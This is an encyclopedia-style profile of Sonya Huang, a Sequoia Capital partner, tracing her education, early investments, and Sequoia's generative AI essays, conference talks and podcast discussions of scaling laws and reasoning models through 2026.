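# Sonya Huang: career and work as an AI investor at Sequoia Capital

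## Education, finance and the first years at Sequoia, to 2021

Sonya Huang is an American investor and a partner at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California, that buys shares in young private companies in the hope that a few will grow very large. She joined Sequoia in 2018 and now works mostly on artificial intelligence. Her investments include OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, and some smaller companies that sell tools to people building with AI. She also co-writes Sequoia's essays on generative AI, co-hosts its podcast, Training Data, and speaks at its yearly conference, AI Ascent.

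Investors matter to the history of AI because large models cost a lot of money before they earn any. Huang helps decide which laboratories and toolmakers get that money, and so which technical approaches anyone can afford to try at scale. She also publishes her reasons, so readers can compare her predictions with what she funded and what happened afterwards.

### How Sequoia invests

A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, known as limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments. The firm's own partners choose which companies to invest in. A fund traditionally runs for about ten years, and by then the firm is supposed to have sold the shares and returned the proceeds.

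A startup raises money in rounds, each at a newly negotiated price. It starts with a seed round, when it may have little more than a plan, and then raises a Series A, a Series B and so on. The lead investor sets the terms of a round and usually invests the most. One of its partners often joins the company's board, which can replace the chief executive or approve a sale. Some investors get only an observer seat, which lets them attend board meetings but not vote.

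Huang works in growth investing, which means investing in private companies after the seed and early rounds, when they already have a product and customers. Growth investors pay a higher price than seed investors, but they can study sales figures that don't yet exist at the seed stage.

Sequoia is 54 years old, according to *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’* (Dina, 2026). *Sequoia's Unexpected Steward Shakeup* (Newcomer, Dotan and Renbarger, 2025) cites data from Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford on "unicorns", private startups worth at least $1 billion. Between 1997 and 2024, Sequoia backed 112 American unicorns before they reached that value, more than any other venture firm. Roelof Botha led the US and European business from 2017 and the whole firm from 2022. Alfred Lin and Pat Grady replaced him in November 2025.

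When Huang joined Sequoia, it was larger and divided into more teams than it is now. Botha said in a 2021 podcast interview that the firm had separate early and growth teams, along with departments for marketing, talent and technology, according to the Chinese trade outlet 投中网, in *红杉怎么活成了自己“最讨厌”的样子？* (2026). He had just announced a permanent fund that would free Sequoia from the ten-year cycle and let it hold its best companies long after they went public. His successors have since halved the number of general partners and wound down the permanent fund, according to Colliander (2026), in *Sequoia halverar antalet partners*, which cites the Financial Times. In November 2026 they also merged the investing teams and closed the London office, according to Dina (2026), in *‘We simply don’t see the need’*.

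### Education and first jobs

Huang comes from Mountain View, in Silicon Valley. In her profile on Sequoia Capital's website, *Sonya Huang*, she describes growing up in a "semiconductor family" of immigrant engineers, learning to code in third grade, and seeing the dot-com boom and bust around her. She attended the Harker School, a local private school, until 2010 and Princeton University from 2010 to 2014, according to The Org's *Sonya Huang*, a profile in an online directory of company staff. She graduated summa cum laude in economics, according to INBOUND's *Sonya Huang*, a speaker biography for a business conference.

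The Org also credits her with minors in computer science and in statistics and machine learning. Princeton began offering undergraduates a certificate in statistics and machine learning in 2013–14, according to Amstat News' *Center for Statistics and Machine Learning Established at Princeton*. That was Huang's final year, so she would have been among the first students able to earn it.

As a freshman, Huang took an advanced course on the recession with the labor economist Alan Krueger. When President Obama nominated Krueger to chair the Council of Economic Advisers, Krueger asked her to join him as an intern. She did statistical and policy analysis for speeches, internal memos and high-level discussions, according to Harker Quarterly's *Alumna Huang Finds Academic Inspiration at White House* (2012). She was most interested in inequality and mobility between generations. She told the magazine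 that the experience had inspired her to get a doctorate and become an academic economist, though she was about to spend the summer at Goldman Sachs in New York.

Huang went into finance, first as an investment banking analyst at Goldman Sachs and then as an associate at TPG, a private equity firm, according to a second version of The Org's *Sonya Huang*. Junior bankers build the financial models behind mergers and share sales. Private equity firms mostly buy established companies, and their associates spend much of their time working out what a business is worth from its accounts. Both jobs are similar to growth investing.

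Huang plays down this period on her profile page, writing that she does not think of herself as a "finance person" and would rather read a technical paper than go to an industry conference. She adds that AI has interested her since college, where she trained neural networks for computer vision on brain scans and astrophysics data. (A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many internal numbers until its answers improve.) The certificate makes this plausible, but only her own account supports the detail about the brain scans, and she wrote it more than a decade later, when all her work was in AI.

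### The 2019 interview

Sequoia published *Meet Sonya*, a short Q&A with Huang, in 2019, about a year after she arrived. Much of it is light, but it is the best record of how she worked before she was known for AI.

She advised founders to keep things simple. She said the most compelling founders can explain within the first few minutes of a meeting why their company exists, which most people find hard. She also thought products suffer when their makers keep adding features. She tried to think long term, reminding herself after a good meeting that a company takes ten years of hard work to build, and after a bad one that the next great company might be close by.

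Sequoia's partners met every Monday in sessions Huang called "full-contact". At first, she said, "I was trying to win every argument and getting nowhere". After reading Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, she began to save her effort for what mattered and let minor disagreements stand.

That was probably a sound adaptation to the way Sequoia reaches decisions. Grady described the system on a podcast in December 2025, according to a summary by 投中网. Partners score each proposed investment from 0 to 10, and nobody may give a 5. If everyone gives a 6, the firm may well decline, because nobody feels strongly. If three partners give a 9 and three give a 1, it may go ahead. Sequoia had kept scores for more than ten years, and Grady said that agreement among the partners was not a useful predictor of how an investment performed. Under such rules, a junior partner needs only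 a few colleagues who believe in the company as much as she does. The Monday meetings ended in November 2026, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Sequoia Capital Is Closing Its London Office and Flattening Its Partner Structure* (2026).

In a remark relevant to later events, Huang said in the interview that when Sequoia misses an opportunity and gets a second chance, its partners have to be humble and look at the company with fresh eyes. AI does not come up in the interview. Huang wished she understood macroeconomics and complained that its models mostly left out the banks, even after a crisis that the banks had inflated. A personality interview is weak evidence of professional interests, but this one suggests that her public identity as an AI investor came later.

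### Early investments

Her profile page lists companies with the year each "first partnered" with Sequoia, which isn't necessarily when she began working with them. The list includes Nubank, a Latin American digital bank that Sequoia first backed in 2013, when Huang was still a student, and Armis, a security company that partnered with the firm in 2015. Partners take over companies from one another, so the page shows which companies she has worked with, but not whether she chose them.

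The INBOUND biography credits her with having "led or co-led" Sequoia's investments in Gong and Streamlit, among others. Conference biographies usually come from the speaker's own office, and the phrase could describe a large or a small share of the work. The Org and Seedtable's *Sonya Huang*, an entry in a startup database, list her board positions. These are somewhat firmer evidence of her role, since the partner responsible for an investment normally joins the board.

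| Company | What it does | Sequoia's first investment | Huang's recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | Analyzes a sales team's conversations with customers | Growth, 2019 | Led or co-led (INBOUND); board member (The Org) |
| Glossier | Sells its own beauty products online | Growth, 2019 | Board observer (The Org) |
| Attentive | Sends personalized text messages for brands | Growth, 2019 | Board observer (The Org) |
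| Dashlane | Protects passwords and online identities | Growth, 2019 | Board observer (The Org) |
| dbt Labs (then Fishtown Analytics) | Lets data analysts prepare data with the methods programmers use for code | Growth, 2020 | Board observer (The Org) |
| Census | Copies customer data from a company's central store into its everyday software | Early, 2020 | Board member (Seedtable) |
| Streamlit | Open-source software for building data applications in the Python language | Not on her profile page | Led or co-led (INBOUND); board member (The Org) |
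| Apollo | Software for running a sales operation from end to end | Growth, 2021 | Board member (The Org) |
| Fintual | Online investing for consumers in Latin America | Growth, 2021 | Board member (The Org) |

Huang's claim to an investment is strongest for Gong and Streamlit, where she was credited with the deal and also had a board seat. She was a board observer at Glossier and dbt Labs, which suggests that a more senior colleague may have held the vote.

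LittleSis, a public database of business and political connections, dates Huang's work with AI companies to 2019 and names Gong and Streamlit as examples. Gong fits that description, since its product depends on software that can interpret recorded speech and text. Streamlit gave data scientists a quick way to show colleagues the models they had trained, but sold no AI of its own. It belongs with dbt Labs and Census to a group of investments in software that handles a company's data, and that group reflects Huang's interests in these years better than a general bet on AI does. Her other investments were those of a generalist, in companies dealing with cosmetics, text messages, passwords and savings.

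An earlier version of Sequoia Capital's page *Sonya Huang* listed Attentive, Census, Dashlane and Fintual, together with Cribl, which filters the data that computer systems produce, and Amplitude, which analyzes how people use software. The current version omits all six and adds AI laboratories and chip companies from 2026, so it gives the impression that she specialized earlier than she did.

### OpenAI, 2021

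Sequoia first invested in OpenAI in 2021. OpenAI was then a research laboratory that trained large language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then write it. Training such a model is expensive and takes large clusters of specialized chips. Running the finished model to produce answers, called inference, costs far less per answer, but the cost recurs with every use. Huang now bases her investment thesis partly on this distinction. In 2021, an investor mainly had to judge whether a bigger model would be enough of an improvement to justify the higher cost of training it.

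OpenAI's researchers had reason to think so. Their models used the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Experiments had shown that when developers increase computing power, data and model size together, a transformer's prediction error falls smoothly, by roughly the same proportion for each tenfold increase in computing power. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. A laboratory could therefore use them to estimate how well a model would predict text before paying to train it, but not how much people would pay for the model.

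Huang describes the investment on her current profile page. She met the OpenAI team more than a year before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, when the company was a "pre-product research lab". She says her first meeting with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, convinced her that building ever larger transformers was the modern counterpart of "the discovery of fire". She adds that "the investing job really becomes very simple" for anyone who believes this and expects the scaling laws to hold.

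The same page discusses companies that Sequoia first backed in 2026, so she wrote this about five years after the meeting. The earlier version of the page also describes meeting OpenAI before ChatGPT but doesn't mention fire. In it, Huang recalled being struck by the team's conviction about how the scaling laws would unfold, and by "the guts to just go for it". The two versions are compatible, but the earlier one is about the team's character. The larger claim, about the technology's importance, appears only in the newer version, after events had made it easy to believe.

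The OpenAI investment was unusual for a growth investor. Sequoia lists it under "Growth", a category for companies with products and customers, but Huang remembers a laboratory that had no product yet. The partners must have had little of the usual evidence and relied heavily on the scaling argument and the people making it. It is uncertain how much of the decision was Huang's. She had been at the firm for about three years, Sequoia's OpenAI page names four partners (Lin, Grady, James Flynn and Huang), and she writes of "our" first meeting. Her biography uses the phrase "led or co-led", and "co-led" is probably the safer description here.

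Vinod Khosla invested in OpenAI before Sequoia did, putting in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion when it was still a nonprofit with no clear way of making money. He told Fortune (2026) that it was the largest first check he had written in 40 years, and that he sent his limited partners a letter apologizing for how foolhardy it looked. The same article values Microsoft's later 27 percent stake at about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth around $500 billion.

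Whatever Huang concluded in that first meeting, Sequoia was cautious about investing more. According to an investigation by The Information, summarized in Shopifreaks' *Sequoia Capital chases AI deals at valuations it once rejected* (2026), the firm passed on chances to add to its early position, and Botha doubted that AI model builders were worth their valuations. Newcomer and colleagues also write that Sequoia could have backed OpenAI much more aggressively. They count this among three theories of why the partners removed Botha in 2025, but they give more weight to his brusque management.

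## The first generative AI essays and investments, 2022 to 2023

In September 2022, Huang and Pat Grady made the case for generative AI in *Generative AI: A Creative New World*, an essay on Sequoia Capital's website. Sequoia had first invested in OpenAI the year before, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the essay appeared. The essay ends with Huang's and Grady's email addresses and an invitation to founders, so it was partly an advertisement for Sequoia as an investor.

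### The argument of the first essay

Huang and Grady first distinguished two uses of AI. Analytical AI finds patterns in existing data, for example to detect fraud or predict when a delivery will arrive. Generative AI produces something new, such as a paragraph, a picture or working code. They wrote that until recently, machines had no chance of competing with people at creative work.

They divided the field's recent history into four waves. In the first, before 2015, the best language models were small and could classify and predict but not write convincing text. In the second, researchers raced to build larger models, helped by the transformer, which trains faster because computers can do more of the work in parallel. The computing power used for training grew about a millionfold between 2015 and 2020, and models passed human scores on tests of image recognition and reading comprehension.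 In the third, starting in 2022, new techniques cut the cost of training and running models, and more developers gained access to them, in some cases through open-source models that anyone could download.

Huang and Grady expected the fourth wave to bring "killer apps", products so useful that people adopt a new technology to get them. They thought these would come from the application layer, the companies that build products on foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data) instead of training the models themselves. They drew a comparison with the iPhone, whose camera, GPS and constant connection had made new kinds of apps possible. They admitted that the first generative products, like the first iPhone apps, were "somewhat gimmicky and thin".

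Huang and Grady estimated in the essay that generative AI could make the billions of people who do knowledge or creative work at least 10 percent more efficient or creative, and so could create trillions of dollars of economic value. They gave no wage figures. For illustration, if a billion workers each produce $20,000 worth of work a year, a 10 percent gain would be worth $2 trillion a year.

The 10 percent figure is the weak step in Huang and Grady's argument because they cited no study for it. Their closest evidence was that GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was generating nearly 40 percent of the code in projects where it was installed. That doesn't measure how much more work the programmers finished. Huang and Grady also expected the gains to raise the market value of companies, but competition could instead pass much of the benefit to customers through lower prices.

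To explain which startups would last, they described a data flywheel. A product attracts users, and the users' choices, such as which of several suggested logos they keep, become training data. The company uses that data to fine-tune its model, training it further for a narrow task. The better model attracts more users, who supply more data. A startup that began this cycle early could stay ahead of later rivals, even if they all built on the same foundation model.

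Huang and Grady named GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, as a co-writer. In a postscript, they said it had helped with writer's block, suggested uses for generative AI and produced "entire sentences and paragraphs of text", though not the whole article. They used Midjourney, an image generator, for the illustrations. They didn't mark GPT-3's sentences, so readers can't tell how much of the argument it supplied. The method matched their view that models were already good enough to write first drafts.

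### The market map and the reception

In October 2022 Sequoia published a market map, a chart that sorts a field's startups into categories. The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) includes the first version, dated October 19. Huang posted a second on October 24 and thanked the "hundreds of folks" who had sent additions and edits, according to Data Phoenix's *Gen AI market map by Sequoia Capital venture investors*. The research firm CB Insights then expanded the map to 250 companies in 45 categories, according to Communications Today. Such maps are useful to the investors who make them because founders who want to be included get in touch.

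The essay and map appeared during a surge of investment in generative AI. Investors put at least $1.37 billion into generative AI companies across 78 deals in 2022, almost as much as in the previous five years combined, Griffith and Metz reported in the New York Times article *A New Area of A.I. Booms, Even Amid the Tech Gloom* (2023). The article quotes Sequoia's "trillions of dollars" among investors' "sweeping proclamations".

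Within weeks, another investor pointed out weaknesses in the argument. In *Introducing: the Scale Generative AI Index*, Kaufmann (2022) listed nearly 200 companies for Scale Venture Partners and conceded that the recent pushback against the hype was "very much warranted". He asked whether fine-tuning would still give startups much of an advantage once a far more powerful model, such as GPT-4, came out. He also expected a "border war" between the companies that train foundation models and those that build on them.

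In ArnoldIT's *Sequoia on AI* (2023), the technology writer Stephen E. Arnold noted that the word "money" never appears in the essay, which he found odd for a firm whose business is money. He is right about the word, but the essay does discuss market value, business models and trillions of dollars. His other objection, that Huang and Grady measured success by users and model performance and hardly discussed accuracy or bias, is stronger. They gave risks two sentences, saying that questions about copyright, safety and costs were "far from resolved". They discussed biased and harmful outputs in a later podcast interview, according to NVIDIA's *Sequoia Capital's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang on Generative AI*.

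### The 2023 scorecard

A year after the first essay, Huang and Grady (2023), in *Generative AI's Act Two*, graded their own predictions, this time with GPT-4 as the third author. They listed five errors:

1. Progress was faster than they had expected. They had thought that code as good as an intern's, Hollywood-quality video and natural-sounding speech were nearly a decade away. Voices from ElevenLabs and films made with Runway changed their minds.
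2. GPUs, the chips that train and run large models, were scarce. Many companies had plenty of customers and could grow only as fast as they could get Nvidia's latest chips.
3. Applications and models did not separate. Huang and Grady had expected some companies to specialize in training models and others in building products, but the most successful products came from companies that did both. They still thought the separation would come.
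4. Incumbents, the large established companies, reacted quickly. Google brought out Bard and Duet, and Adobe brought out Firefly. Many areas that had looked empty in 2022 now had "more competition than opportunity".
5. Data gave weak protection. The data that application companies collected didn't keep rivals out, and the next foundation models might wipe out whatever advantage it gave. Customers' working habits and networks of users seemed to last longer.

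The fifth error is the most serious for an investor, because the first essay used the flywheel to explain how a startup could keep its lead. An investor who followed that essay closely would have backed companies that rented a model and relied on user data to protect them. Kaufmann had questioned both ideas the month after the essay appeared.

Huang and Grady said they had been right that generative AI would matter, that killer apps would emerge, that giving developers access would lead to unexpected uses, that products would grow beyond autocomplete and first drafts, and that copyright and ethics would become contentious. These successes are more mixed than the list suggests. The prediction about copyright and ethics had been little more than a remark in 2022. Their evidence that generative AI mattered included the venture capital flowing into the field, which their own essay and map had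 encouraged.

Huang and Grady's strongest evidence was for their prediction about killer apps. They wrote that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in six weeks, while Instagram had taken two and a half years. But ChatGPT is also an example of the third error, because OpenAI both trained the model and sold the product. None of the eight kinds of application in the 2022 essay was a general-purpose chatbot. Huang and Grady had correctly predicted a huge consumer success, but they had expected it to come from a different kind of company.

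### Why users left

In the new essay, Huang and Grady worried mainly that people tried AI products and then stopped using them. They compared each app's daily active users with its monthly active users, a common measure of habitual use. The median AI app had 14 percent of its monthly users active on a given day. Some of the best consumer companies had 60 to 65 percent, and WhatsApp had 85 percent.

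At 14 percent, the average user opened the app on about four days in a 30-day month (0.14 × 30 = 4.2), compared with about 25 for the average WhatsApp user. The same average could come from a few people who rely on an app every day and many who look at it once.

Voicebot's *Generative AI Apps Struggle With Retention and Engagement* gives more numbers from the essay's charts, including one-month retention (the share of new users still there a month later).

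| Measure | Median AI app | ChatGPT | Median established app | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month retention | 42% | 56% | 63% | YouTube, 85% |
| Daily users as a share of monthly users | 14% | 14% | 51% | WhatsApp, 85% |

The established apps' median of 51 percent is a fairer comparison than WhatsApp's figure, but most of the AI apps are still far below it. Character AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, reached 41 percent, much higher than the other AI apps. The charts cover only mobile apps, so they leave out people who used ChatGPT in a web browser and programmers who used Copilot on their computers. They probably understate how useful AI was at work.

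Huang and Grady concluded that generative AI had plenty of demand but had not yet proved its value. In "Act One", they wrote, developers had started from the technology and made novelties. In "Act Two", they would start from a customer's problem and solve all of it, with the foundation model as only one part of the product. For example, a company might connect the model to its own documents so that the answers contained fewer invented facts, or let the software handle a batch of customer-support requests by itself instead of helping an employee write replies faster.

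These figures help to test a criticism made in early 2023 by François Chollet, a deep learning researcher at Google, who complained that in AI "narratives based on zero data are accepted as self-evident". Harrison Dupré's *Deep Learning Expert Says GPT Startups May Be in for a Very Rude Awakening* reported his comments and quoted the Sequoia essay as an example of investors' enthusiasm, though Chollet was describing the general mood. In Chollet's pessimistic case, language models would find limited success in marketing and copywriting, and the boom would turn out to be a "complete bubble". In his optimistic case, generative AI would become a common way of using most technology products. He thought the most likely outcome was somewhere in between.

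Chollet had a point about the evidence. The 2022 essay offered no usage figures for most of the products it described, and the figures Huang and Grady published a year later were poor. But his pessimistic case was wrong. By 2025 ChatGPT had an estimated 800 to 900 million weekly users, according to the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's *State of Consumer AI 2025*. Chollet also objected to investors who expected AI to transform civilization within two or three years. That objection doesn't apply to Huang and Grady, because the first error they admitted was expecting progress to be slower than it was.

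### The investments

Huang's investments in this period do not closely match the essays. Her Sequoia Capital profile dates the firm's first investments in Hugging Face, Glean and Fireworks AI to 2022 and lists Keen Technologies without a date.

Hugging Face runs an online library where researchers and companies share AI models, and sells services for running them. It raised $100 million in May 2022 at a reported valuation of $2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation* (2022). Lux Capital led the round and Sequoia joined it, so INBOUND's statement that Huang "led or co-led" the investment can only refer to Sequoia's share. Huang, Grady and David Cahn were the three Sequoia partners on the investment, according to Sequoia Capital's *Julien Chaumond*, a page about one of the founders.

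She and Grady explained their reasons in Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Hugging Face*. They wrote that transformers were making text as easy to analyze as numbers, with uses from fraud detection to sorting groceries. These uses are analytical AI by the definitions in their later essay.

Huang's role is clearest at Glean, which sells a search engine for the workplace. It connects to all of a company's software so employees can find a document without knowing which program it is in. She is the only partner named on Sequoia Capital's *Arvind Jain*, a page about Glean's founder, and The Org lists her as a board member. Glean raised $100 million in 2022 at a valuation of $1 billion. Glean says Sequoia led the round, while Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Glean* uses the word "co-lead".

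In the press release, Huang said that 45 percent of Glean's monthly users were active on a given day, according to MarTech Series' *Glean Raises $100M Series C At $1B Valuation*. The average monthly user was therefore active on 13 or 14 days in thirty, or more than half the working days in a month. Huang was already using this measure to judge companies a year before *Act Two*. Glean's 45 percent isn't quite comparable to the 14 percent of the later AI apps, because people have more reason to open a tool that their employer has installed. The investment has done well on paper, with Glean's valuation reaching $7.2 billion by June 2025, according to Glean (2025).

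Fireworks AI sells inference, which means it runs models for other companies. Lin Qiao, who had headed PyTorch, the software that most researchers use to build neural networks, at Meta, founded the company in 2022 with six other engineers from Meta and Google, according to Fireworks AI's *Meet the Founding Team*. By October it was raising a Series A from Benchmark and Sequoia, as Newcomer reported in *Generative AI Startups Are Burning White Hot* (2022). Huang shares the investment with Alfred Lin, according to Sequoia Capital's *Lin Qiao*, and has a board seat.

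Sequoia led Fireworks' next round, in 2024. The company raised $52 million at a valuation of $522 million, bringing its total to $77 million, according to Kisaco Research's *Fireworks AI raises $52M led by Sequoia at $522M valuation*. In *Fireworks*, Huang explained that companies often build a first demonstration on a very large closed model, which she compared to a Cadillac. Once they have many customers, the large model becomes too slow and expensive, and a smaller model tuned for the task may work better. Fireworks sells fast access to these smaller models.

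Keen Technologies is the smallest of these investments and the least related to the essays. John Carmack, the programmer known for the video games Doom and Quake, started it to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most of what people can. He raised $20 million in August 2022, according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023). The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross led the round and Sequoia took part, according to Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup*. Carmack said he could have funded the company himself, but that having other people's money at stake would make him more disciplined. Apart from the entry on Huang's profile, there is little evidence of her role in the investment.

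Only Glean belonged to the application layer, and in 2022 it mostly found existing documents instead of generating new ones. Hugging Face and Fireworks sell tools to application developers, and Keen is a research laboratory, as OpenAI was when Sequoia first invested. The list may be incomplete, since Huang's profile leaves out some of her older investments and could omit applications that failed. Sequoia had backed Hugging Face and Glean before the first essay came out.

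Still, the tool companies were well placed for the market that Huang and Grady had failed to predict. When GPUs are scarce, customers will pay a company that can get more answers out of each chip. *Act Two* also reported that customers wanted to be able to switch between models, which made a library of models and a service that runs many of them useful. Rival firms were also unsure that applications would win. a16z wrote in early 2023 that it was so far "not clear" that the biggest generative AI companies would be applications, though it was tempting to expect this.

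## Reasoning models, the podcast and the conference, 2024 to 2025

In March 2024, six months after *Act Two*, Huang was still worried that people tried AI products and then stopped using them. She raised the problem again at AI Ascent, a one-day conference that Sequoia has held every year since 2023.

The second edition of the conference, on March 20, 2024, brought 100 founders and researchers to San Francisco, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2024* (2024). The speakers included Sam Altman, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Andrej Karpathy, then an independent researcher. The third, on May 2, 2025, drew more than 100 people, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025), and its speakers included Altman again, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jeff Dean of Google. Some sessions are off the record, and Sequoia posts videos of others. In both years, three partners gave the opening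 talks: Grady on the size of the market, Sonya Huang on the current state of AI, and Konstantine Buhler on the more distant future.

### The 2024 talk

Huang spoke for about ten minutes, according to a transcript of Sequoia Capital's *The AI opportunity* (2024). She recalled that at the first AI Ascent, in 2023, the partners had said AI promised large productivity gains but warned that success would take time. She now cited results from Klarna, a payments company that was using OpenAI's models to handle two-thirds of its customer service inquiries, the work of 700 full-time employees. She put generative AI's yearly revenue at about $3 billion, excluding the largest technology companies. Companies selling software over the internet had taken nearly a decade to reach that level.

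She compared the $3 billion with the roughly $50 billion companies had spent on Nvidia's chips in 2023. "The math isn't mathing yet", she said. By her figures, the industry earned six cents for every dollar it spent on chips, before paying for energy and buildings. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a chip bought in 2023 can earn money for several years and the $3 billion excludes some of the biggest sellers of AI.

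Huang also admitted she was surprised that more and more laboratories were training foundation models and raising very large rounds, while the application layer was "just getting going". A year earlier, she had expected foundation models to set off a burst of new application companies. Users told Sequoia that they gave up on AI apps because the products could not reliably do what the demonstrations had shown. She expected better models to narrow that gap.

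She made four predictions for 2024:

1. AI products would develop from copilots, which make suggestions to a person, into agents that can do a task without one.
2. Models would become better at planning and reasoning, because researchers were finding ways to give them time to work through a problem.
3. AI would move into hospitals, defense and other fields where errors are costly.
4. Companies would put their prototypes into regular use, so more computing power would go to inference and less to pre-training.

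The second prediction came true within six months, when OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. Huang was well placed to make it because Sequoia owned shares in OpenAI, and Noam Brown, who worked on o1, spoke at the conference the same day. The first prediction was early by her own later standard, since she declared 2026 "the year of agents" two conferences later, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026).

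### Training Data

Sequoia launched its podcast in June 2024. Huang and Grady hosted the first episode, with Harrison Chase of LangChain, according to Sequoia Capital. Huang and Grady are the regular hosts, but other partners take turns. Alfred Lin has hosted alone, and Huang has shared episodes with Shaun Maguire and Stephanie Zhan. The series now has more than 75 episodes, according to the firm, and some are recordings of AI Ascent sessions.

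The guests on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data* are mostly founders and researchers, and many have business ties to the hosts. Five of the first 18 episodes listed had guests from companies on Huang's investment list: LangChain, Fireworks AI, Magic and, twice, OpenAI. These ties give her access to people who rarely explain their work at length, but also a reason to present that work favorably.

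Huang and Grady published short essays alongside the first three episodes. In the third essay, *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, published in July 2024, they suggested that a general intelligence might need a certainty in reasoning that cannot be found in language. By October they were describing o1, a language model, as the first example of "true general reasoning capabilities".

### How o1 uses extra time

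They explained the change in Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act o1*, published in October 2024, with o1 credited as a third author.

A language model with only pre-training starts answering a question immediately. OpenAI trained o1 to first write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. It did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The computing power a model uses while answering is called inference-time compute, and it increases with the length of the chain.

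Extra thinking time helps with only some questions. Huang and Grady borrowed an example from Brown, who had said on their podcast that thinking longer doesn't help anyone name the capital of Bhutan. It does help with a Sudoku puzzle, Brown explained in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, because a solution is hard to find but easy to check.

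Huang and Grady compared o1 with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It worked in stages:

1. In training, AlphaGo learned to imitate expert players from about 30 million recorded moves, then improved by playing against itself.
2. During a game, it simulated many ways that play might continue from each promising move.
3. It gave each possible future a score, an estimate of how likely it was to lead to a win.
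4. It played the move with the highest expected score.

AlphaGo depended on search. Brown said it took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the best humans when it had to play instantly.

The third step is the difficult one to copy. A Go program can play a simulated game to the end and check who wins, and a model that writes code can run it and check whether it passes its tests. There is no similar check for the first draft of an essay or a travel plan, and Huang and Grady gave this as the reason o1 was stronger in mathematics and coding than in writing.

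Scoring matters so much because it lets a program choose among many attempts. If a model solves a certain problem in 5 percent of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. A reliable test can then pick out the correct answer. Fifty drafts of an essay are much less useful if the program has no good way to tell which is best.

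The AlphaGo comparison explains why more time can help, but it only loosely describes how o1 works. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which Brown said suits Go but fails in poker. With o1, the researchers let the model produce longer chains of thought and found that it began to detect its own mistakes and backtrack. Hunter Lightman, one of Brown's colleagues, had not expected this from a model that predicts one token at a time.

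Huang and Grady's main conclusion was that AI now had a second scaling law besides the one for pre-training, under which a trained model reasons better when it gets more computing power at inference. They expected demand to shift from giant training clusters to "inference clouds" that supply as much computing as each task needs.

They did not mention how much computing power this improvement requires. Brown told them that returns diminish as a model thinks for longer. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, described a similar pattern for pre-training in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 episode. He said that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. If ten times as much computing power raised a test score by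 10 points, a gain of 20 points would take a hundred times as much.

### How Huang questions researchers

Huang tends to ask researchers how far a result can go. In the Sequoia Capital interview about o1, she said the inference chart was as important as the original scaling laws and added, "I'm sorry to be hype-y". She asked what would happen if the model could think for months or years, and whether its IQ might have no ceiling. Lightman replied that the reported IQ of 120 came from particular tests and that o1 did much worse at creative writing. She also asked which criticisms of the model were fair, and he said it was "absolutely not better at everything".

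The interview came out on October 2, according to Sequoia Capital, and the essay used several of its examples. In one, Lightman described a programming problem that o1 solved by a strange method. He said it was not quite a stroke of genius, because the model didn't know the normal solution and had "banged its head" until it found another. Huang and Grady left out this qualification and cited o1's ability to solve programming problems in ways that humans would not as evidence that it could think about problems "in new ways".

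Huang also remarked on how readable the model's reasoning was. Lightman agreed, and said that researchers could read the chains of thought to see how it approached a problem. But OpenAI hid the chains from users, partly for competitive reasons, so outsiders couldn't use them to check the model's reasoning. When Grady asked about this, Brown compared it to keeping a model's weights (its trained internal numbers) private.

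### The Riemann hypothesis and takeoff

Huang asked the o1 team whether almost unlimited computing power would eventually prove every mathematical theorem. Brown said that in theory a computer could write out every possible proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, until it found the right one. This is infeasible in practice because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Lightman thought a model might need a thousand years for some of the great unsolved problems.

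In the essay, Huang and Grady asked whether a model that could think for hours, days or decades would solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. About two years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in the Lean language, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Huang and Grady had imagined a model thinking by itself, whereas Alpöge and Claude found the proof together.

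They were more cautious about takeoff, the idea that an AI system might improve itself continuously and leave all others behind. They called it possible but had seen "no evidence of this". Laboratories kept overtaking one another, and the price of using GPT-4 had fallen 98 percent in about a year. In 2025, Huang told McGrew that rapid progress in coding had led some people to think a takeoff was more likely. He answered that progress had been steady since 2020 and had simply crossed a threshold of usefulness. Her current Sequoia profile, written in 2026, describes the present as "a takeoff moment".

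### Selling work instead of software

The business half of *Act o1* describes a model that Huang and Grady called "service-as-a-software", a reversal of "software-as-a-service", the industry's name for programs that customers rent over the internet. An AI company can sell the finished work, while a traditional software company charges for each employee who uses its product.

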